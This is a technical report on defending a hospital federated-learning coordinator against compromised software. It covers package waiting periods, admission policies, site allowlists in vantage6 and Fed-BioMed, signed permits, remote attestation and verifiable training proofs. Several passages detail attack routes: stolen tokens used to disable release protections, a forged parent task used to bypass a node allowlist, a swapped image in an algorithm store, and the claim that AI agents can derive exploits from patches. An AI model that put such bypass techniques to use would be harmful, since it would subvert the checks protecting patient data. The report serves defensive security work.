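The risk grows with repeated attacks. If five packages in the coordinator's image each had one three-hour incident in a year, the probability of installing at least one bad version would be $1 - 0.875^5$, or 49%. With a fixed rebuild time, the outcome depends on when attackers publish. The 4 a.m. rebuild in California would have picked up the malicious upload in March, but would have finished choosing its packages before the one in October, which came about 40 minutes later.

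A seven-day wait avoids every version in the table but delays every fix by the same amount. If a fix for FLARE's dashboard flaw had come out on 28 April, the day the flaw was disclosed, a coordinator that made no exemption would have stayed vulnerable until 5 May.

This delay may be getting more dangerous. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can immediately work out from a public patch how to exploit the flaw it repairs. It now sends fixes for its most severe vulnerabilities to a private registry first, so that organisations can upgrade before the details become public.

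Urgent fixes therefore need an exemption from the wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose dependency upgrades, skip it for security updates by default, according to PyPI. The coordinator should grant the exemption only when an independent advisory names the version as a fix, because an attacker who has taken over a project can write "urgent security update" in its release notes. Fixes that arrive through a private registry have no public advisory yet, so staff would have to confirm them with the supplier.

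The coordinator also has to measure each file's age from its upload, because a version can gain new files after its release. Willison (2026) reports that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. If a seven-day wait started at the version's release date, an attacker could still add a bad file to a ten-day-old version, and the coordinator would accept it at once.

Willison calls waiting periods probably the best current defence, since someone else may spot the attack first. If everyone waited, fewer victims would report attacks. Users sent PyPI 13 reports about the March versions of LiteLLM, but researchers also scan new packages without installing them in production, and reports from a pool of trusted reporters automatically triggered the quarantine of telnyx. Malware that stayed hidden for more than a week would still pass the age condition.

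### Exceptions and software that is already running

An exception for one flaw in one digest, with a named approver and an expiry date, does limited harm if it is wrong. An exception for a whole package also covers every future version, including malicious ones.

LiteLLM's October release shows how a temporary exception can help an attacker. Normally, an account tied to a physical device in the office had to approve each release. Wang reports that the company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to publish fixes more often, so any two engineers could start and approve a release. The attackers had tokens from two engineers. They could have used the owner's token to remove the rule, but the exception let them attract less attention.

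The list of accepted signers also needs maintenance. LiteLLM says it replaced its image-signing key on 23 October and had switched to short-lived keys by 15 November. A coordinator would have had to update its list twice in about three weeks to keep accepting genuine images. It would also have had to remove the old key, because the malicious release came from the pipeline that used it.

An admission controller normally checks a container only when it starts. If the coordinator had started a FLARE 2.7.1 container on 27 April, the container would have kept running after the next day's advisory. The coordinator therefore needs to check the SBOMs of all running images against new advisories at least daily. KubeDojo lists audits as a strength of Gatekeeper, another policy tool, and reports as a strength of Kyverno.

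The response to a match depends on its cause. A container with planted malware should stop immediately. Advisories such as OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), which covers the March versions of LiteLLM, should trigger this response even without a severity score. For an accidental flaw that outsiders cannot reach, the response might wait until the current training round ends.

Leaving a vulnerable server running can cause an unplanned outage. If its machine fails, Kubernetes tries to start a replacement, which the admission controller rejects because of the new advisory. The coordinator should decide beforehand whether to grant a short exception or leave the federation offline until it has a patched image.

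Going back to an older version is not always safe either. LiteLLM says it published a clean version, 1.83.0, on 30 March, after that month's attack. That version, like every other from 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, later turned out to have a database injection flaw in the code that checks users' keys.

### A promotion gate for language-model artifacts

A similar policy can cover model checkpoints and datasets. Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, propose a "promotion gate" that checks artifacts before they enter training, fine-tuning or deployment. Producers supply two sets of signed claims, both tied to the artifact's digest:

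- **Training claims** cover the data, code, software environment, main settings and hardware behind a model.
- **Release claims** cover the file format, any embedded code, scan results, basic tests and the permissions the artifact needs.

The gate first checks the format and enforces safe loading, which can mean banning pickle files. It then verifies any signatures and provenance, and scans packages and model files for dangerous content. If the organisation already monitors programs as they run, the gate can also use evidence such as unexpected network connections.

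The gate can allow, quarantine or block an artifact. It quarantines artifacts that have too little evidence to allow or block, and records what is missing. In the paper's example, a team downloads an unsigned checkpoint in a format that can run code when it loads. The gate quarantines the checkpoint and requests a safer format or proof of origin. If a trial run in an isolated environment shows suspicious behaviour, the gate blocks the checkpoint.

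Quarantine would be useful for a federation's starting checkpoint, since many public models lack signed provenance and a simple yes-or-no policy would reject them all. Someone still has to review the quarantined files, and a busy team may start approving them without much thought.

The four-page paper is a proposal and reports no measurements of overhead. Tan and colleagues plan to measure delay, throughput, false alarms and the work that quarantine creates, and to test the gate against compromised packages, malicious model files and backdoored checkpoints. They will measure coverage as the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything could score 100%, so the result will mean little without the false-alarm rate.

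The researchers do not claim the gate can stop attackers who adapt to it, and they acknowledge that static checks may miss subtle backdoors. The design also sets no minimum age for packages. A package from a hijacked workflow would have valid signatures, so stopping it would depend on the scanner or the optional monitoring.

### How widely organisations enforce such checks

There seem to be no good public figures on how many organisations enforce admission policies for software artifacts, or how often they misconfigure them. Indirect evidence suggests that many accept new software with little checking. In March, many LiteLLM installs took the newest version automatically. The October version was available on PyPI for under two hours, yet users downloaded it about 49,000 times, according to the security company Wiz (cited in Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed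 hackers to target users*). This figure includes automated downloads and does not measure how many copies an admission controller later refused.

The documentation shows how misconfiguration could happen, but not how often it does. A cluster can appear to have a strict policy while its webhook is set to "Ignore", its exemptions are too broad, or its rules only report violations. The coordinator can find such gaps by regularly checking that the cluster refuses to start a harmless unsigned image, both in normal conditions and with the webhook switched off.

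### Who can change the policy

Anyone with full administrative rights over the cluster can delete the webhook, switch it to "Ignore", exempt another area or add a new accepted signer. Wang reports that in the October attack on LiteLLM, the attackers first tried to get their change to the release repository through its normal approval process, but the restrictions blocked them. They then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off and made the change.

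The coordinator can make the admission policy harder to tamper with by reserving the right to change it for an account that nobody uses for daily work. It can also send a record of every policy change to a system outside the cluster, where the cluster's administrators cannot delete it. One of the five hospitals could receive these records and ask about unexpected changes, such as the webhook going offline at 3 a.m. An intruder with enough access might still stop the records or send false ones, and a malicious coordinator could run the real server on a different cluster.

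The hospitals therefore benefit from admission control only to the extent that they can verify it. A report that every image passed the policy is no more trustworthy than the system that produced it. Each hospital can repeat the checks on its copy of the training image, but not on the running server.

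## Checks that participating sites make before running the coordinator's code

A hospital cannot see whether the coordinator's admission controller works, but it can check what the coordinator sends and refuse to run it. Without its own check, the hospital would run everything it receives. *Making head and neck cancer clinical data Findable-Accessible-Interoperable-Reusable to support multi-institutional collaboration* describes a vantage6 network in which a researcher logs in to the central server and requests an analysis, and the machines at the sites then automatically download the program. An intruder who controls the server can make the same request, and the program runs next to the patient records.

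A check protects a site from a compromised coordinator only if the check runs on a machine the coordinator does not control and relies on information the coordinator cannot change. Depending on the system, the site approves a container image, source code, or an action on a dataset.

### vantage6's allowlists and algorithm store

vantage6's *Overview* lists control for data owners at their own stations among the platform's main functions. The main tool for this is an allowlist at each node:

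1. A developer packages an algorithm as a container image and publishes it in a registry.
2. The data owner, or someone the owner trusts, examines the code.
3. The node's administrator adds the image to the list in the node's configuration.
4. When the server sends a task, the node looks for the task's image on the list. It runs the image if it finds it and refuses the task otherwise.

Gavai, Bouzembrak and colleagues (2023) warn in *Applying federated learning to combat food fraud in food supply chains* against skipping the second step, because owners would then run images whose source code they had never seen.

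*MRI-based and metabolomics-based age scores act synergetically for mortality prediction* (Mateus, Garst and colleagues, 2024) used this procedure to study ageing in 10,826 participants from three Dutch cohorts. The team computed a SHA-256 digest for each container image and helped the data owners examine the code. Each station then set its own list of images and ran only those.

Reviewing an algorithm can take specialist knowledge. *Risks and Technical Debts*, from the Dutch health project MyDigiTwin, makes the node's administrator responsible for checking that an algorithm adds suitable differential-privacy noise before enabling it. Few hospital administrators could judge from the code whether the noise is suitable.

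vantage6's algorithm store lets sites share the work. It is a catalogue to which developers submit algorithms and in which reviewers approve them. A site that trusts the store can accept its approved algorithms without repeating the review, but it then depends on the reviewers and on the store's software. If the coordinator hosts the store, one intruder may be able to reach both.

### Fed-BioMed's training plans

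In Fed-BioMed, a hospital research framework led by the French institute Inria, sites approve source code instead of images (Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues, *Fed-BioMed*, 2023). A researcher writes a "training plan", a Python program that defines the model, loads the data and runs the training. Each site inspects the plan and approves or rejects it. The site's node computes a digest of the code and checks it at every training run, so nobody can replace the plan after approval.

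Three French cancer centres used the approval feature while training a model to outline the prostate in MRI scans. The training ran for 40 rounds, and one approval could cover all of them because the code stayed the same. The scans were public, and the researchers measured accuracy and running time, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice a malicious plan.

Cremonesi and colleagues say that approval adds a layer of protection but is not a definitive safeguard. Sites have to switch it on. The digest covers the plan but not the libraries already on the node, so a malicious version of a training library could run under an approved plan. The 2023 version also did not strictly require plans to read data through Fed-BioMed's own components, which control access to files, so reviewers had to look for code that opened files in other ways.

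The design assumes that researchers may be malicious but that the server follows the protocol. A digest check at the node would still help against a compromised server if the approval never passes through that server.

### Federated Computing as Code

Fenoglio and Treleaven (2026), in *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC) Sovereignty-Aware Systems by Design*, propose signed permits called capability tokens, which a requester attaches to each request. The process has four steps:

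1. Each organisation proves that it controls its private key, and a registry records the matching public key. Sites keep local copies of these public keys.
2. An issuer acting for the organisation that holds the data turns its rules into a list of permitted actions, signs the list, and ties it to one holder's key.
3. The holder sends a request with the token and a fresh signature over details of that request.
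4. A verifier at the site checks both signatures and looks for a permission that covers the request. It does not need to consult an outside service.

Each permission has four parts:

$$\tau = (r, a, s, c)$$

Here $r$ is the resource, $a$ the action, $s$ the scope, and $c$ any further conditions, such as an expiry date. A hospital might let a clinic train a model ($a$) on its scans ($r$) for one heart study ($s$) until 31 March ($c$). The verifier would refuse a request to export the scans or to use them in another study. A thief who copied the token could not use it without the clinic's private key.

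This permit does not specify which program may do the training, so the clinic could send code that the hospital had never seen. Fenoglio and Treleaven exclude misuse of data after admission from their threat model. Their financial trading example does tie a permit to a hash of the program, its configuration and, optionally, its model weights. A hospital could similarly include the digest of the training image in each permit.

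Fenoglio and Treleaven built a prototype that uses images of handwritten digits in place of medical scans. Its tests check that the verifier refuses requests with the wrong purpose, the wrong patient group or another holder's key. The prototype cannot immediately revoke a valid token, so a thief with both the token and the key could use them until the token expired. A central hub calls the verifier before passing on a prediction request, and an intruder on the hub could skip that call. A real federation would therefore need a verifier on each hospital's own machines.

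| Design | Who approves | What they approve | Where the check runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| vantage6 allowlist | The site | A container image | The site's node |
| vantage6 algorithm store | The store's reviewers | A catalogue entry that names an image | The site's node, using the store's records |
| Fed-BioMed | The site | The source code of a training plan | The site's node, at every training run |
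| FCaC | An issuer for the data's owner | An action on a dataset | A verifier at the site |

Other frameworks have also given sites more control over what they run. In 2023 Cremonesi and colleagues found no built-in way for sites to control which models ran in FLARE, OpenFL or Flower. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) reports that FLARE sites can now enforce their own policies and add a job review. Flower's commercial platform can restrict sites to applications that a trusted party has vetted and signed. The company Apheris lets data owners specify who may run which computations and within what limits. Staff from all three suppliers contributed to the blueprint, so they were partly describing their own products.

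### A task that skipped the check

A vantage6 task can start further tasks, each of which stores its parent's ID in a "parent_id" field. Before version 4.1.2, a node did not check a task's image against its list of allowed images if this field had a value, presumably because the parent had already passed the check. But the server supplied the field. According to OSV's *GHSA-vc3v-ppc7-v486*, an intruder on the server could give a task a fake parent, and the node would run an image that was not on its list.

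This flaw, CVE-2023-47631, defeated the allowlist when the server was compromised, which is when a site needs it most. In September 2023, Gavai and colleagues had written that vantage6 kept data secure even if someone compromised the server, because nodes ran only certain algorithms. The project disclosed the flaw two months later. Fluid Attacks' *CVE-2023-47631* lists every version before 4.1.2 as affected, including version 2.3.4, which the food-fraud study used.

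OSV's *CVE-2023-47631* (2023) gives a severity score of 7.2, reduced because the attacker must already have high privileges on the server. This reduction makes little sense for a hospital, since the allowlist exists to protect it from someone with those privileges.

There was no workaround, and each hospital had to upgrade its own node because the faulty code was in the node's software. Upgrading only the coordinator's server would have left all five hospitals exposed.

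The missing check was easy to add, but the underlying mistake could occur in any field of a task. A site's decision must not depend on anything the coordinator can set:

| Information in the task | What a compromised coordinator could do | What the site should rely on |
|---|---|---|
| Parent task | Invent one | The same image check for every task |
| Image name and tag | Point them to different content | A digest that the site computes itself |
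| Approval status | Mark any image as approved | The site's own list, or a signature from a reviewer whose key it already has |
| Researcher's name | Use someone else's | The researcher's signature on the request |
| Minimum number of participants | Lower it | A minimum in the site's own settings |

The coordinator can still suggest values for these fields. For example, a site might use the parent's number to group tasks in its log, as long as the number does not affect whether the image may run.

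### An image that changed during review

The algorithm store had a different flaw, CVE-2026-73652. One developer could edit another's algorithm while it was awaiting approval or under review, because the software did not check who owned the entry. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-73652* (2026), the attacker could change the image or its tag, so that reviewers and nodes would trust an image the original developer had not submitted. GitLab's *GHSA-47w6-gwp4-w6vc* (2026) notes that the attack works only if nobody notices the change.

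The attacker needs a developer's account on the store but no access to the coordinator's server or any hospital. The flaw's score of 7.1 reflects a serious loss of integrity but no loss of confidentiality. This seems to understate the risk to a federation, since the substituted image would run at every site that accepted it, with access to that site's private data.

Approving a digest instead of a catalogue entry would prevent the swap. Suppose a reviewer inspects an image whose digest starts with 3f7a, and an attacker changes the entry to an image whose digest starts with 91c2:

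| Event | Reviewer approves the entry | Reviewer signs the digest |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer inspects the image | 3f7a | 3f7a |
| Attacker edits the entry | It now names 91c2 | It now names 91c2 |
| Reviewer approves | The entry, and therefore 91c2 | 3f7a |
| Hospital's node downloads the image | Runs 91c2 | Refuses 91c2, which has no signature |

The reviewer has to compute the digest from the copy they inspected. If they copied it from the store's page at the end of the review, they would sign 91c2, which is not the digest of that copy. Reviewers who read the source code on a website also need evidence that the image was built from that code, such as a provenance statement or their own rebuild.

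*Cortex-FL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a digest check in a system where AI agents arrange the training. A signed manifest specified the digest of the model package. When an agent altered the package before delivery, the receiving computer rejected it. The demonstration used only four computers, but comparing digests works the same way at any scale.

No fix was available when the flaw became public. OSV's *CVE-2026-73652* (2026), last modified on 19 August 2026, still lists none, and OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3703* (2026) reports no workaround. A later vantage6 release may have fixed the flaw without an update to these records, so operators should check the release notes for versions after 5.0.2. Until they have a fixed version, sites can keep their own lists of digests instead of accepting everything the store approves. MITRE's *CVE-2026-73652* (2026) includes CISA's assessment that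 nobody was known to have exploited the flaw, but CISA made it on 13 August, the day the CVE appeared.

### Why approved code still needs isolation

An image that passes every check may still do more than its reviewers expected. Before vantage6 version 5.0.0, a malicious algorithm could potentially read the input and output files of other algorithms on the same node, according to Tenable's *CVE-2026-54533* (2026). If a hospital had approved one algorithm for a heart study and another for a cancer study, a malicious heart algorithm might have been able to read the cancer study's files without permission.

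As a workaround, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3401* (2026) recommends restricting which algorithms may run on the node. This reduces the risk, but it relies entirely on reviewers recognising every malicious algorithm. Separating the files would protect the cancer study even if reviewers missed one. Sites that upgraded to 5.0.0 for this reason still had to deal with the algorithm store's flaw, which affects versions 5.0.2 and earlier.

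A site can isolate approved code by giving each run:

- read-only access to the one dataset it needs;
- a separate folder for temporary files, which the node deletes afterwards;
- no internet access and no access to other hospital systems;
- limits on processing time, memory and the size of the output.

According to Health-RI, a Dutch health-data organisation, a node on the vantage6 platform starts each algorithm in a temporary network, where the algorithm can reach only the data sources and services that the node makes available.

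Isolation cannot stop every leak, because federated learning requires the code to send back a model update, and a malicious training program could hide patient data in it. A network restriction would let that update through, whereas a reviewer might recognise the attack in the code. Sites therefore need to review the code as well as isolate it.

### The cost of reviewing every change

A federation that wants its sites to properly review each training image has to release new images less often than nightly. If all five hospitals had to approve every nightly image, they would make a total of 1,825 decisions a year. With monthly releases they would make 60, plus any for urgent fixes.

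If every site must approve a change, the federation also has to wait for the slowest site to finish its review. If each of five hospitals has an 80% chance of finishing within two days, independently of the others, the chance that all five finish in time is $0.8^5$, or 33%. Cremonesi and colleagues warn that even minor changes to a training plan may cause "insufferable delays" in such a federation.

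Fed-BioMed reduces these delays by separating a plan's code from its arguments. A researcher can change an argument, such as the model's dropout rate, without a new approval. But some arguments affect privacy. An intruder might leave the approved code unchanged and set the training to a single step on a tiny batch, which makes records easier to reconstruct from the update. Each site should therefore also limit the arguments. Fed-BioMed lets sites override certain training parameters, and Apheris lets data owners set bounds.

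Another way to reduce review work is to have less new code to review. *Bringing the Algorithms to the Data* (2022) describes PHT-meDIC, a medical analysis platform where researchers add their algorithm and data query to approved base images that contain the necessary libraries. Reviewers can then focus on these additions, while the platform's operators regularly scan the base images for vulnerabilities. Someone still has to review each new base image, and a mistake there affects every algorithm built on it.

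If the hospitals finish their reviews at different times, they may end up with different versions. The coordinator could wait for all of them, which would leave a known flaw unpatched at every site, or it could train with the hospitals that are ready. Suppose only A and B have approved the new version, and it produces model updates that cannot be combined with those from the old version. If A and B train as a separate group, secure aggregation cannot hide their updates from each other. A minimum group size would prevent this, but it would also stop the training.

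Approval without inspection is the hardest problem to detect, because the log records hasty and careful approvals the same way. A federation could occasionally submit a harmless test change that breaks an obvious rule, such as a script that tries to open a file outside its dataset, and count how many hospitals reject it. It could also require two named reviewers for changes to code that reads data or sends results, and one for routine changes.

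### Outside auditors

When five hospitals each review the same code, they repeat much of the same work. Kassem and colleagues' blueprint, which the engineering consortium MLCommons led, suggests a way to share it. A "policy engine" collects evidence that a request meets the data owner's rules and issues a "capability package". A "guardian" where the data is held then accepts the package if it comes from the policy that the owner chose. Owners can change their rules without reconfiguring the guardian.

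In the blueprint's example of federated learning, a hospital allows only algorithms it has already evaluated. It accepts federated averaging but not a method that sends an update after every small training step, because that exposes more about the data. A trusted third party checks the purpose of the research, and software checks the choice of algorithm, its settings and the number of participants. The hospital could also allow customised algorithms if an outside auditor or an automatic analysis of the code finds them secure. It could require researchers to simulate privacy attacks, and could reject a model that proves vulnerable.

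An outside auditor could spend more time on the code than any one hospital and would probably have more expertise. The hospitals would also share the cost. But they would all depend on one auditor's judgment, and an auditor paid by the coordinator has a reason to please it. The hospitals should choose the auditor together, get its signing key directly, and require each signature to cover the image's digest. They could still reject an image that the auditor had approved.

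Automatic analysis takes less work than manual review and can run on every version of the code. It works best for clear rules, such as a ban on network connections, and is less likely to catch a data leak that looks like ordinary training.

Kassem and colleagues recognise that a central policy engine is only as trustworthy as its host, and propose spreading it across a shared ledger and protected hardware. With five hospitals, it might be simpler for each to run its own engine. The example's minimum of two data providers is also too low for secure aggregation, for the same reason that A and B should not train alone. The blueprint is a proposal and contains no test of the complete system.

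### Phones and other consumer devices

None of these reviews would work for a federation of phones, because most owners could not judge the code. If prompted to approve it, almost all of them would do so quickly, without inspecting it.

When a phone participates, its software rather than its owner has to decide whether to run the coordinator's code, for example by running only programs that independent auditors have signed. The owner then depends on the auditors and on the company that supplies the phone's software, which is often the company that runs the coordinator. Public logs let outside experts inspect the programs on owners' behalf, and devices can use hardware reports to check which program a server has loaded.

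## Remote attestation: proving what the coordinator is running

The five hospitals can inspect the training image that the coordinator sends them, but not the server that receives their updates. Phone owners have even less evidence to rely on, because one company usually supplies the software on both the phone and the server. *Policy-Based Federated Learning* (2020) treats the server and the code on the device as a single platform that users have to trust, and notes that the company that makes the app often makes the platform too.

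### The case against trusting the provider

A provider can publish a protocol that hides every update and still control all the software that runs it. The client program creates the masks and adds the noise. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (2023) acknowledges that most of its system's privacy protection depends on the client code alone. A dishonest provider, or an intruder with its release keys, could ship a client that omits the masks without changing the published protocol. The paper's safeguards are infrequent software updates, client code that outsiders can audit, and signed images that give every device the same version.

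Other critics focus on the server. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* concludes that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise to protect themselves, though that much noise makes the model less accurate. The server picks the participants, can add devices of its own and controls the model, and users cannot meaningfully check any of this. The threat is realistic, since Google researchers once added 189 devices under their control to the live training system for Google's keyboard. The paper also notes that two or three employees can usually approve a code change, so a small group could collude. An intruder would need only those employees' accounts, much as LiteLLM's attackers needed tokens from two engineers.

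*Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues that secure aggregation cannot withstand a fully malicious server without a trusted third party, and that federated learning would be unnecessary if participants had to trust the server anyway. These claims are too strong for a compromised coordinator, because an intruder who arrives after an honest key exchange cannot undo it, and a server that receives only updates holds less data than one that stores everyone's records. Participants still need evidence about the software on the server, which a description of the protocol does not provide.

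In *Federated Learning in Practice*, Daly, Eichner and colleagues at Google (2024) acknowledged that existing systems let outsiders verify little of what the server did, and that even work on the devices could be hard to verify. Their main proposal was remote attestation, in which a server's hardware signs a report of the code it has loaded. Bonawitz and colleagues had suggested this in 2016 for the key exchange alone, while the 2024 proposal covers all the server code that handles private data.

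### How a server proves what it has loaded

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), the processor feature that isolates a program from the machine's operator. Suppose the hospitals' coordinator runs its aggregation program in one:

1. As the program starts, the hardware computes a digest of the code and settings it has loaded. This digest is the measurement.
2. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the TEE.
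3. Hospital A sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
4. The hardware signs the measurement, the nonce and the program's public key. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the signing key.
5. Hospital A's verifier checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with the value it expects.
6. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts its update with the program's public key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

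Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning, write the measurement $m$ and the signed report $q$ as

$$m = H(\text{code} \,\|\, \text{config} \,\|\, \text{init}), \qquad q = \text{Sign}(sk_{\text{TEE}},\; m \,\|\, \text{nonce} \,\|\, ud)$$

Here $H$ is a hash function, $\|$ joins pieces of data, "init" is the program's initial state, $sk_{\text{TEE}}$ is the hardware's signing key, and $ud$ is any extra data, such as the program's public key. Each part of the report blocks a different trick:

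| Part of the report | What an intruder could do without it |
|---|---|
| Hardware signature | Invent a report on an ordinary machine |
| Measurement | Run a different program in a genuine TEE |
| Nonce | Replay yesterday's report after replacing the program |
| Program's public key | Forward a genuine report, then substitute its own key and read the update |

The expected measurement must come from somewhere other than the coordinator's server. It usually covers firmware and the operating system as well as the program, so it differs from the image digest that the hospitals already know. The hospitals have to calculate it from published software, ideally with a reproducible build, or get it from a reviewer they trust. If the coordinator rebuilt its server every night, they would need a new expected measurement each time.

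### Google's keyboard system

Google now uses attestation to train models for Gboard, its Android keyboard. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) set out the underlying design, and Daly and colleagues describe the 2026 system that runs the training. Phones now upload encrypted training data instead of computing model updates. Servers then train the model inside TEEs based on AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX, which each protect a whole virtual machine.

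A key management service, itself a cluster of TEEs, decides which programs can decrypt the data:

1. The phone fetches a public key from the key service and checks that the service's software appears in a public transparency log.
2. It checks that the log also contains the access policy for its data. The policy includes the full text of the permitted Python program and the digests of the software that will run it.
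3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to that policy and uploads it.
4. Later, a "root" server asks for the decryption key. The key service compares the root's firmware, kernel, operating system and container with the policy, and gives it the key only if they all match.
5. The root runs the program. It can share heavy work with "worker" servers, but first opens an encrypted channel to each one and checks its measurements.
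6. The program releases its results, such as a model with noise added.

The phone can therefore verify, before it uploads anything, which programs will ever be able to read its data. If an intruder changed the training program, the key service would receive a different attestation and would not release a key.

The key service also prevents the operator from repeating a round to learn more. Suppose a round's true result is 21, and the program releases 24 after adding noise. If the operator could rerun the round and get 19, the average would be 21.5, closer to the truth than either result. To prevent this, the root can release a result only if it updates a record in the key service at the same time. In Daly and colleagues' example, a program releases a model every ten rounds and fails during round 206. It can resume from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but no earlier.

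The operator can still load some settings while the program runs, and these do not appear in the log, so auditors have to check what the program does with them. Daly and colleagues publish an example policy that caps the privacy budget at 0.58, and the program stops if it would exceed that limit. A hospital federation could protect its minimum group size in the same way, by writing it into the attested program instead of the job settings.

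### What Google measured

Daly and colleagues compared the new system with the one it replaced. The privacy budgets below use zCDP, a form of differential privacy in which a smaller number means stronger protection.

| Model and measure | Earlier system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese: devices that contributed | 8.5 million over 38 days of training | 17.8 million in about 6 days of uploads |
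| English: noise setting for a budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
| English, live test: privacy budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English, live test: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

In the live test, each group had 3.5 million devices. People typed about as fast with the new model as with the old one and corrected its suggestions about as often, although the new model's privacy budget was a third of the old one's.

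Most of this gain comes from collecting the data before training starts. The earlier server had to use whichever phones were idle. Of the 35.5 million phones available during the Japanese training run, 20.5 million never received a task and 6.5 million received one but never finished it. The new server already has the uploads, so it can use each phone's data equally often and space those uses far apart, which reduces the noise it needs. Attestation made this possible by giving Google a defensible reason to move the data off the phones.

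The move also makes a TEE breach more serious, because an attacker could get training data instead of model updates. The key service removes access to the data after a set period, but only on a "best-effort" basis. The operator can also see which uploads each round uses, though not their contents. Daly and colleagues acknowledge that today's TEEs have security limitations, including side channels, such as timing or memory activity, that leak information about a program's data. They have so far trained models of up to 10 million parameters, and expect that much larger ones may need graphics processors in the worker servers.

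The system addresses the objection about the server better than the objection about the client. Researchers can read the public log without owning a phone, but the phone's software controls whether the phone checks the log and which key it uses. For Gboard, the company being checked also supplies that software. A hospital can avoid this problem by running a verifier it chose itself.

### VerifiableFL: proof without secrecy

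*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary TEEs are poorly suited to proving how a model was trained. An attestation report normally describes the program when it starts, not what it did in a particular round. TEEs also depend on secrets. An attacker who used a side channel to copy the private key from the hospitals' aggregation program could impersonate it, and every hospital would still see a valid report.

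One proposed alternative is an "exclave", which protects a program from interference but contains nothing that has to stay secret. An attacker who reads all of its memory still cannot forge its results. The only secret is the signing key, which a separate security processor holds and never gives to any program.

VerifiableFL runs each step of a round in its own exclave: training, adding noise, combining the updates and updating the model. After each step, the security processor signs a record containing digests of the inputs, the code and the outputs. An auditor then links the records by matching the output of one step to the input of the next. This lets the auditor check five claims:

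- Everyone ran the agreed code.
- Nobody altered data on its way between steps.
- Nobody skipped the noise or left out an update.
- Each site's dataset stayed the same throughout training.
- Each site cleaned its data as agreed.

With an ordinary log, the coordinator could list all five hospitals' updates and still publish an average that left out hospitals B and E. In VerifiableFL, the signed record ties the result to the inputs and code that produced it. The approved averaging program could produce that average only if its inputs excluded the updates from B and E, and the auditor would see from the record that those updates had not been used.

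This catches cheating but does not prevent it, and an auditor may not find it until training has finished. Exclaves also do not hide the hospitals' updates, so Guo and colleagues suggest adding secure aggregation. Their prototype adds noise to each update.

They built the prototype on FLARE and tested it on Microsoft's Azure cloud with four clients over ten rounds. The six models ranged from a small image classifier to GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. Training was 5% to 11% slower than with unprotected FLARE, compared with 1% to 7% slower when FLARE ran in ordinary TEEs. Auditing simulated records for 100 clients and 1,000 rounds took only 19 seconds.

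No available processor fully supports exclaves, because the design requires changes to AMD's firmware. Guo and colleagues used a virtual security chip in place of the missing feature. They say this substitute performs similarly but is slightly less secure. The prototype is therefore better evidence of the design's speed than of its security.

| | Google's system | VerifiableFL |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Limit what the server can do with private data | Show how a model was trained |
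| Time of the check | Before the server can decrypt anything | Later, when an auditor examines the signed records |
| Effect of a memory leak | Private data or keys may escape | Records remain trustworthy, but data may escape |
| Largest model reported | 10 million parameters | 124 million parameters |
| Status | Trains Gboard models | Prototype with emulated hardware |

### Zero-knowledge proofs and the claims that are practical

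A zero-knowledge proof can show that a calculation was correct without special hardware. The party that did the calculation produces a mathematical proof, which others can check without seeing the private inputs. Rizzini and colleagues reviewed 13 systems, seven based on these proofs and six on TEEs. They divided what such systems can prove into seven claims and estimated how easy each is to implement, with 5 the easiest:

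| Claim | Systems that address it | Ease |
|---|---|---|
| A site used the dataset it registered | 2 | 4 |
| A site trained the model by the agreed method | 6 | 1 |
| A site's update is within agreed limits | 5 | 3 |
| A site's update is not a copy from an earlier round | 1 | 5 |
| The coordinator accepted the right set of updates | 2 | 4.5 |
| The coordinator combined them correctly | 10 | 2 |
| The coordinator gave everyone the same result | 3 | 5 |

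The ease scores, which are the researchers' own judgement, suggest that a federation could gain a lot from some neglected checks that are easy to carry out. For example, publishing one digest of the model in a shared log can be enough to prove that everyone received the same model. This would expose a coordinator that sent a crippled model to four hospitals and the real one to a fifth.

Correct aggregation is the most mature of the harder claims. In zkFL, which uses zero-knowledge proofs, the server needed about 15 minutes per round to prove that it had correctly combined updates from 32 clients for ResNet18, a fairly small image model. Checking the proof took another 7.5 minutes. For the larger ResNet50, the times were 55 and 27 minutes. VerifiableFL took about 5 seconds for the same claim with GPT-2, but with only four clients and on different machines. A hospital federation that runs one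 round a day could tolerate either delay.

*End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) extends cryptographic proofs to aggregation rules that compare updates and filter out suspicious ones. If the proof passes, the released model must be the result of applying the published rule to all the updates. This would stop a coordinator from dropping a hospital's update and claiming the filter rejected it.

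Proving that a site trained correctly takes much more computation. Rizzini and colleagues cite reports of 6 to 22 minutes per training step for medium-sized image models, or about 4 to 15 days for 1,000 steps. *Falafel* (Bontekoe, Bootsma and colleagues, 2026) presents a modular proof of training designed for federations. For models of ordinary size, however, TEEs are still more practical.

Zero-knowledge proofs have a lasting advantage in audits because they do not depend on a chip manufacturer. To check an old TEE report, an auditor needs the manufacturer's certificates from that time and has to trust that nobody had stolen the signing key. Neither method can show that training data was harmless. For example, a hospital could register a poisoned dataset, train on it as agreed and produce valid evidence for every step.

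### Vulnerable programs and unread code

A report identifies a program but cannot show that it is safe. If the hospitals' coordinator had run FLARE 2.7.1 in a TEE, the hospitals would have received valid reports for software with a critical flaw. An attacker with one hospital's stolen credentials could have exploited FLARE's message format to run code inside the server after it started. The measurement from startup would not have changed, so later reports would also have matched. The TEE might also have hidden the attack, since the coordinator's own monitoring tools cannot see inside it.

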